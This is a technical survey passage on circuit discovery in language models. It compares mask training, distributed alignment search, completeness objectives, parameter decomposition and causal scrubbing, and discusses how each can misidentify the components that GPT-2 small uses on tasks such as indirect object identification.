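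Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter an IOI prompt, each testing something different. Using new names in the same pattern shows where the model represents the names. Changing which name is repeated also shows where it represents their positions, and removing the repetition tests whether the model detects repetition at all. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the proposed mechanism is supposed to depend on.

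### Every circuit in a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the circuits that can match a very small network, which is impossible to do for GPT-2. The researchers trained the network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which gives 18 connections and at most 262,144 subsets of them. They deleted everything outside each candidate circuit, checked whether what remained still gave the right answers, and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy.

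They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. A circuit can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both its inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If everything above 0.2 counts as on, the neuron is an OR gate. If only values above 0.6 count, it is an AND gate. Each choice also changes how the neurons in the next layer can be read, so the number of interpretations multiplies.

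Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that corresponded to the algorithms' intermediate steps. A group passed if replacing its activations with those from another input affected the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 placements of these steps that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so even experiments inside the network didn't leave a single explanation.

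These counts overstate the problem in some ways. Circuits that differ only by one idle connection count separately, so the 85 circuits may implement fewer than 85 mechanisms. The first search also compared only the final answers. Some circuits that agree on every answer probably assign those answers different probabilities, and a KL objective would distinguish those circuits.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they searched only the sparser circuits. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. They had expected this because a network with more to compute should have less spare capacity. A language model is far larger than these networks and also has far more to compute, so we can't infer from these results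 how many circuits to expect in one.

### Waking a dormant path

In all the cases so far, the circuit's parts do the same thing in the full model as they do in the circuit. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an experiment can produce the right output through parts that are normally inactive.

They studied a finer kind of intervention than switching a component on or off. A component's activation $h$ is a list of numbers, and a researcher can replace its value along a single direction $v$ (a vector of length 1) while leaving the rest alone:

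$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v,$$

where $h'$ is the activation on another prompt. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction for which this replacement changes the model's output in the intended way. Like mask training, it leaves the weights frozen and judges success by the output.

Makelov and colleagues give a small example of a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero.

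Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation for 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The third unit hasn't changed. The output changed because the patch turned a difference in the disconnected first unit into activation in the dormant second unit, so the direction only appears to carry the input.

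Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on IOI. They used DAS to find one direction for the signal of the repeated name's position in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP lies between the heads that send this signal and the Name Movers that read it, but Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP contributes little. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the patch's intended effect.

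| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Only the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the MLP direction, the disconnected part is the component that the layer's output weights map to zero. For the residual-stream direction, it is the component that has no direct effect on the three Name Movers. Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but hardly changes the residual-stream direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name.

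Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and they regard such directions as an ordinary feature of how networks represent information. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because the third unit in the copying network fails it even though that unit carries the input. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which has no effect on the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which does. Patching along the whole direction moves the output from 1 to 5, while patching along only the second piece moves it from 1 to 1.8, or 20% of the full effect.

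That figure depends on leaving the second piece at its reduced length. If it is stretched to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output reaches 5 and the third unit passes. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because what remains after removing its disconnected part points the same way. Without the stretching, the illusory direction retains 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is unreliable there. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles.

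The two groups also disagree about the result in GPT-2 small. The MLP direction flipped the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues take to mean that DAS found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a direction that shifts the preference by almost half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer. They report a stronger effect for recalled facts, such as making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each of those directions was trained on a single pair of facts and may only have learned to return one answer.

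Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two signals about position that normally cancel, and the patch changed only one of them, though Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare, yet Makelov and colleagues expect to find directions like the patched one in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate. They also found one with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is their best evidence because it doesn't rely on the disputed test. If a patch works just as well in a layer that has learned nothing, we can't conclude from its success that the trained layer performs that function.

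This exact problem doesn't arise in Edge Pruning, because a switch on a whole head or MLP can't select one direction inside it. Masks can still activate dormant parts in other ways, for example by removing one of two inputs that normally cancel, or through the trained constants of optimal ablation. Bhaskar and colleagues cite the illusion as a limitation of their method, and acknowledge that a circuit could match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

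### How Edge Pruning's circuits hold up

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether the edges in their circuits matter in the full model. For each edge $e$ in a circuit $C$ of a model $M$, they measured

$$m_e = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, M \setminus e), \qquad c_e = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C \setminus e),$$

which are the divergences from the full model after removing the edge from the model and from the circuit. They did this for one circuit on each of four tasks: two versions of IOI, Greater-Than and gendered pronouns. Every edge that was important in the model was also important in the circuit, and the relationship was almost linear.

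Some edges had no effect in the model but a small effect in the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the model has backups for these edges and the circuit doesn't. The definition of $c_e$ could also overstate the effect. Removing an edge that does nothing in the circuit gives the circuit's original divergence from the model rather than zero, so only divergence above that amount reflects the edge's effect.

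This is evidence of use, since $m_e$ comes from the full model with only one edge missing. It would also expose the OR gate, where removing the surviving path has no effect in the model but a large effect in the circuit. It wouldn't expose the cancellation of +3 and −3, because it covers only edges inside the circuit. Removing the +2 part lowers the logit difference from 2 to 0 in both the model and the circuit, so that circuit would pass perfectly. An edge can also be equally important in both without carrying the same information.

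Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks. The circuits for a task had nearly the same size and KL divergence, but their edges differed. For each of the 66 pairs of circuits per task, they divided the number of edges the two circuits shared by the number in at least one of them. The result was generally between 0.5 and 0.7.

An IOI circuit in this experiment has about 800 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Two such circuits share about 530 edges at an overlap of 0.5 and about 660 at 0.7, while two random sets of 800 edges would share about 20. So training repeatedly finds many of the same edges, but about a sixth to a third of each circuit can change without much effect on how well it matches the model.

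Redundant paths probably explain only some of this variation. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary Edge Pruning with a version trained to include both inputs of an OR gate, with 30 random seeds each. At 500 edges per IOI circuit, pairs of circuits from the second version differed in about 45 fewer edges than pairs from the first. Two 500-edge circuits with an overlap of 0.6 differ in 250 edges, so if the two groups' circuits were equally variable, missing OR inputs would account for less than a fifth of the difference. Many of the other edges may have effects so small that the size penalty barely distinguishes them.

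Together, the two experiments support the claim that the model uses edges that reappear across runs and also matter when removed from the full model. They give much less reason to think the model uses an edge that appears in only one run. Bhaskar and colleagues advise checking any conclusion from a circuit on the full model.

### Can several circuits be correct?

Perhaps we should not expect a single right explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model, and more than one explanation may do so. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

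The comparison works for the copying network, where rotating the hidden layer gives a second description of the same computation. It works less well for most competing circuits, because they imply different results when a part is removed. A circuit containing only the +2 part implies that removing the +3 part from the model would have no effect, and removing it shows that this is false. For the OR gate, either path is sufficient, but a circuit with only one path wrongly implies that the other does nothing, so the better explanation includes both.

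Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't resolve these disagreements. The two one-path circuits are the same size, and in the cancellation example the smallest circuit is the misleading one. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that they couldn't use simplicity to single out one explanation in their networks.

Any circuit with a low KL divergence from the model is enough for predicting outputs on the same kind of prompt. But editing the model, or predicting its behavior on unfamiliar prompts, requires knowing which parts it depends on. Experiments can often identify those parts, but removing edges one at a time isn't enough when their effects duplicate or cancel each other, and 20 disputed edges already give more than a million combinations to test.

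## Objectives that ask for more than matching outputs

Most mask training scores a circuit only on runs where everything outside it is ablated at once. Other objectives also score runs where only the circuit is ablated, or where some of the excluded parts stay active. Each targets a particular way a circuit can be wrong despite matching the model's outputs.

### Making the rest of the model fail

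If a circuit contains only one of two duplicate paths, the rest of the model can still do the task using the other one. DiscoGP, the method that masks both edges and weights, penalises this. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, train it on a weighted sum of three losses, $L_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparse}}$. The last is a size penalty, and the first two are

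$$L_{\text{faith}} = -\sum_x \ln p_z(\hat{y}(x) \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_x \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \ln p_{1-z}(y_k \mid x).$$

Here $p_{1-z}$ is the output of the complement (the model with every switch reversed), and $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the possible answers, such as the two names in IOI. The completeness loss is lowest when the complement gives every answer the same probability.

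The target $\hat{y}(x)$ is the full model's top-ranked answer, whether or not it is correct. DiscoGP therefore rewards a circuit for copying the model's mistakes, as a matching objective does. But it does not use the model's probabilities, so it also rewards overconfidence, as a task objective does. Yu and colleagues reject KL divergence over the whole vocabulary because it penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task.

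Wang and colleagues defined completeness much more strictly. If $F$ is the logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, they require $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. The 26 heads in their circuit have 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. The complement test covers only the case where $K$ is the entire circuit.

Yu and colleagues don't report a run of DiscoGP without the completeness term, so their results don't show how much the term contributes. Their nearest comparison is with ACDC, which has no such term. They scored both methods' circuits with zeros as the replacement.

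| Task | Chance | ACDC: circuit | ACDC: complement | DiscoGP: circuit | DiscoGP: complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 50% | 85.2% | 54.6% | 98.0% | 26.0% |
| IOI | 50% | 51.6% | 50.6% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Factual questions | near 0% | 0.1% | 5.0% | 98.5% | 0.31% |

On IOI, ACDC's complement fails even though it wasn't trained to fail, but ACDC's circuit fails too. A failing complement therefore shows only that the circuit contains something necessary for the task. On grammatical agreement, DiscoGP's complement scores well below chance, so it still contains information about the right answer. The loss barely penalizes below-chance accuracy. A complement that gives the right answer a probability of 0.49 on every prompt is always wrong, but its loss is only 0.0002 above the minimum.

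All the prompts in this experiment repeat the first name, so a circuit could get the perfect IOI score by copying the second.

Researchers still use the three-part loss. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies it to models that process sound.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, who studied OR gates in GPT-2 small, prefer a different way to bring in the missing paths. A complement test alone needs only one input of each AND gate, because removing that input is enough to break the gate. They also argue that a completeness score is incompatible with greedy searches such as ACDC. Instead, they require the circuit to match the model in both directions between a prompt $x$ and its altered version $\tilde{x}$:

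$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\Big[D\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_C(\cdot \mid x, \tilde{x})\big) + D\big(p_M(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\,\|\,p_C(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}, x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the same as the first but with the two prompts swapped, so the circuit's edges carry the altered prompt and all other edges carry the original. If the circuit omits one input of an OR gate, that input is still active on the original prompt and turns the gate on, so the output no longer matches the altered run.

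In a comparison of ordinary and two-way circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on IOI, Greater-Than and grammatical agreement, removing the two-way circuits from GPT-2 small did more damage. The two-way circuits also matched the model about as well as the ordinary ones. The two-way objective adds roughly a second set of runs at each step.

### Circuits that pass and still disagree

A circuit can pass the complement test without being the only one that does. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained edge masks on GPT-2 small with DiscoGP's loss and added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit $R$:

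$$L_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e),$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges and $\sigma(l_e)$ is the expected value of the switch on edge $e$. On IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges with only 96 edges in common. Both were right on every prompt, and their complements scored 46.2% and 45.8%.

The second circuit's complement contains 1,062 of the first circuit's 1,158 edges, but it fails. It may fail because it lacks the other 96, or because about 30,000 other edges interfere with the 1,062. Either way, its failure does not show that the second circuit contains everything the model uses for IOI.

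The penalty isn't the main reason the circuits differ. In 20 runs without it, the circuits averaged 987 edges, but only 20 edges appeared in all 20 circuits.

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for the same task are active in the model's ordinary run. That goes further than the evidence, because zero ablation with a target of one right answer is a combination that can create a solution. Their smallest IOI circuit suggests that this sometimes happens. It has three edges and is right on 86.7% of prompts:

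1. from the input to the first MLP
2. from that MLP to the values of head 7 in layer 10
3. from that head to the output.

Head 7 in layer 10 is one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the correct name in the full model. The missing edges suggest how it can produce the right answer here. With no input to its queries or keys, the head attends equally to every token, so it suppresses each name in proportion to how often that name appears. The wrong name appears twice, so the head suppresses it more than the correct name. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves IOI by counting names.

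The three edges also show why single removals are a poor test. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

### Training on a predicted change

Both completeness methods ask which parts belong in the circuit. Desiderata-based masking also asks what the parts do. A desideratum here is a statement of how the output should change if a hypothesis about some components is right. The mask selects components to receive their activations from a second prompt, $\tilde{x}$, while the rest of the model runs normally on $x$. If the hypothesis predicts the answer $t(x, \tilde{x})$, training minimises

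$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\big[-\ln p_m(t(x,\tilde{x}) \mid x, \tilde{x})\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m \rVert_0,$$

where $m_i = 1$ means that component $i$ gets its activation from $\tilde{x}$.

In IOI, the target can distinguish one role from another. Let $x$ be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and $\tilde{x}$ be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". The predicted answer differs depending on what information the chosen heads carry.

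| What the chosen heads carry | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Whether the first or second name is repeated | "Mary" |
| The name to output | "Alice" |
| Nothing relevant to the choice | "John" |

Training a mask towards "Mary" is meant to find heads that signal a position, and training one towards "Alice" is meant to find heads that copy a name. An ordinary matching objective would put both kinds in the same circuit without distinguishing them.

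Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, used a similar loss on GPT-2 small. The model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". For the second prompt, they replaced the profession with a word for the opposite gender, as in "The man said that". Their method, DiffMask+, minimises

$$\frac{\tilde{p}(y_o \mid x)}{\tilde{p}(y_c \mid x)} + \lambda\Big(\sum_{i} P(m_i \neq 0) - \alpha\Big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\tilde{p}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

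Here $p$ is the full model's prediction and $\tilde{p}$ is its prediction after the replacement. The first term is the probability of the stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the other pronoun. The second term pushes the mask towards $\alpha = 10$ of the model's 144 heads, and the third, with $\beta = 1$, preserves the rest of the model's behaviour.

Suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 0.4, "he" 0.1 and everything else 0.5. Swapping the two pronouns' probabilities lowers the ratio of "she" to "he" from 4 to 0.25, with a KL divergence of 0.42. Another set of heads might produce the same ratio with "she" at 0.02, "he" at 0.08 and everything else at 0.9, but the KL divergence would then be 0.93. The KL term therefore favours heads that affect which pronoun comes next over heads that affect whether a pronoun comes next. The KL term also conflicts with the first term, because even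 a perfect swap changes the distribution.

Five of the ten heads that DiffMask+ found were also found by both ACDC and a method that tests heads one at a time. Four were unique to DiffMask+, and Chintam and colleagues think this may be due to the KL term. Most of the heads were in the last layers.

Because 134 heads keep running normally, a change in the pronoun is direct evidence that the model depends on the other ten heads. The evidence that these ten carry bias specifically is weaker, because "man" differs from "nurse" in actual gender as well as in stereotype. The heads may carry information about gender in general.

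As a further check, Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned only those heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, which pairs more stereotypical sentences with less stereotypical ones, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Fine-tuning ten random heads left it at 0.58. On WinoBias, another test of bias, fine-tuning the random heads did slightly better, scoring 0.61 against 0.62 for the chosen heads. Fine-tuning is also an indirect check, and the paper cites evidence that locating a fact inside a model doesn't predict whether editing it there will work.

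### Removing any part of the rest

A matching objective removes all the excluded parts together, so parts that cancel disappear without a trace. A stronger requirement is that the output should hold when any subset $S$ of the excluded parts $E$ is missing. Researchers can train on the average over random subsets or on the worst one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S \subseteq E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_{M \setminus S})\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{S \subseteq E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_{M \setminus S}).$$

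In the earlier example of a circuit that left out parts that contribute +3 and −3, removing both has no effect. Removing only the first gives a KL divergence of 0.83, and removing only the second gives 0.24. The average over all four subsets of the two parts is 0.27, so even random removals would detect the pair.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, built a training method on random removals. They don't take heads or neurons as the parts. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, each the product of a column vector and a row vector, and train these vectors so that the sum reproduces the original weights. For each input, small networks predict how important each subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $g_c(x)$ is this importance, the method multiplies subcomponent $c$ by

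$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 1).$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays fully on. One with importance 0 can be set anywhere from fully off to fully on, and the output should stay the same. Training minimises the difference between the outputs of the randomly weakened model and the original. It also penalises importance, since otherwise the method could match the outputs by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1.

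No one can check every combination, because there are infinitely many. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey found that one random draw per training step was enough to recover the known mechanisms in several toy models.

But in a larger model, random draws can miss a harmful combination. Suppose a circuit excludes 31,000 edges, half of which raise the logit difference by 0.001 each while the other half lower it by 0.001 each. Removing all of them leaves the difference unchanged, and removing a random half typically shifts it by only about 0.09, but removing only the edges that raise it lowers it by 15.5.

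In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced the random draws with adversarial ones, chosen to do as much damage as possible. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They call a decomposition mechanistically faithful if every subset of components that contains the important ones is sufficient to produce the output.

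This means that explanations for different prompts can be combined. If one set of components is enough for one prompt and another set is enough for a second, their union must work for both, because adding components can't break either explanation. Ordinary circuits can break when components are added. In the cancellation example, adding the −3 part back to the circuit would reverse its answer.

An adversary would also expose circuits that rely on layer normalisation to amplify a weak signal, as the pruned weight-sparse models did. It could remove the nodes outside the circuit that contribute to the right answer and keep those that make the vector being normalised long, so the circuit's signal would stay weak.

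The example of the 31,000 edges also shows why the adversary needs limits. By adding together enough tiny effects, it could overturn almost any prediction, and only a circuit containing nearly the whole model would pass. If it could change the important parts or insert any activation, no circuit would pass. Bushnaq and colleagues restrict it to the same kind of partial ablations as the random method, so it can weaken an unimportant subcomponent but can't amplify it or reverse its sign. One could also limit the number of search steps, or make the adversary use the same removals on many prompts so that it couldn't exploit a coincidence in one of them.

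The method takes far more computation than training a mask because it must also learn the parts and search for damaging ablations. But it yields predictions that researchers can test on the original weights. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues used their understanding of the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about a model. The researcher first writes down which parts of the model matter and what information each carries. The test then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. Causal scrubbing doesn't train a mask, although one could use its score as an objective.

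1. A part that supposedly doesn't matter gets its activation from a random prompt, with a separate draw for each such part.
2. A part that supposedly carries a certain feature gets its activation from another prompt with the same value of that feature.
3. The same rule applies to the inputs of that part, and so on back to the start of the model.

The usual score is the share of the model's performance that survives,

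$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the outputs come from unrelated prompts.

The second step makes the test stricter than resample ablation, which doesn't intervene on the circuit's own parts. Suppose we hypothesize that some heads in GPT-2 small carry only the position of the repeated name. Their activations should then be interchangeable between any two IOI prompts that repeat the first name, even if the names, places and objects differ. If the swap hurts performance, the heads carry something else that matters. Desiderata-based masking instead tests whether a swap that changes the feature also changes the output.

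Drawing activations separately for each part also prevents many cancellations. If one part promotes the answer to a prompt and another suppresses it, their contributions no longer offset each other when their activations come from different prompts, unless each contribution is the same on every prompt.

One objection is that the test is too strict because of what the replacements add. A part that only slightly affects the task can carry a lot of information about the prompt it came from, and thousands of separate draws can give later components a mixture that never occurs in ordinary text. A hypothesis that correctly describes most of the mechanism could then get a low score because of spoofing from the parts it left out.

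Yu and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that swapped activations in general destroy too little. On IOI, they measured an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between an edge's normal activation and its activation on an altered prompt, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. The swap could still remove the answer, since the prompts differ by one name and the small part of the activation that changes may be the part that matters for the task.

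A high score doesn't prove the hypothesis either. The score is an average, so if the replacements help on some prompts and hurt on others, the effects can cancel out.

### What each constraint lets through

No single constraint rules out all the errors that a matching objective allows.

| Requirement | One of two duplicate paths is missing | Two cancelling parts are missing | Parts have a different role in the full model |
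|---|---|---|---|
| The complement fails | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |
| The output changes as predicted | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out if the roles predict different answers |
| The output survives any removal | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out only if some removal reveals it |
| Causal scrubbing | Ruled out if the swapped path gives a conflicting answer | Ruled out if their effects vary between prompts | Ruled out if the hypothesis specifies the role |

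The complement test misses the cancelling pair because +3 and −3 add up to zero, so the complement still favors neither name. Testing for a predicted change misses it too, since reversing the +2 part alone reverses the answer by the right amount. Removing arbitrary subsets detects the pair but misses duplicate paths, because once a circuit contains one of the two, removing the other is harmless. Combining the complement test with arbitrary removals would cover both errors, though it would still reveal little about the components' roles.

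For a fixed replacement and tolerance, adding a requirement can't make the smallest acceptable circuit smaller, because any circuit that meets all the requirements also meets the original ones. But it may make that circuit larger. The circuit for the OR gate grows from one path to two, and the one in the cancellation example grows from one part to three. In training, the losses trade off against each other, so the result may instead be a circuit of the same size that matches the model less well.

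Few experiments measure this growth. Chen, Zhu and colleagues held circuit size constant, and DiffMask+ is set to keep about ten heads. The best evidence concerns the simpler change from a task loss to a matching loss. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with each loss from several random starting points.

| Task | Loss | Average edges | Accuracy | Overlap of the least similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
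| IOI | Cross-entropy | 320 | 98.65% | 6.4% |
| IOI | KL divergence | 499 | 96.95% | 34.0% |
| Docstring | Cross-entropy | 1,749 | 99.75% | 10.9% |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 3,428 | 88.25% | 34.4% |

The circuits trained with KL divergence were 1.6 to 2 times as large and overlapped much more from run to run, but they were less accurate. Their size alone can't explain the overlap, since random sets of the same size would share only about 1% of their edges on IOI and 5% on docstrings. Chen, Jin and colleagues suggest that matching the model's output across the whole vocabulary favours edges that keep the circuit's general output close to the model's. Some of the edges that reappear may help the model produce ordinary text and have little to do with choosing a name or an argument.
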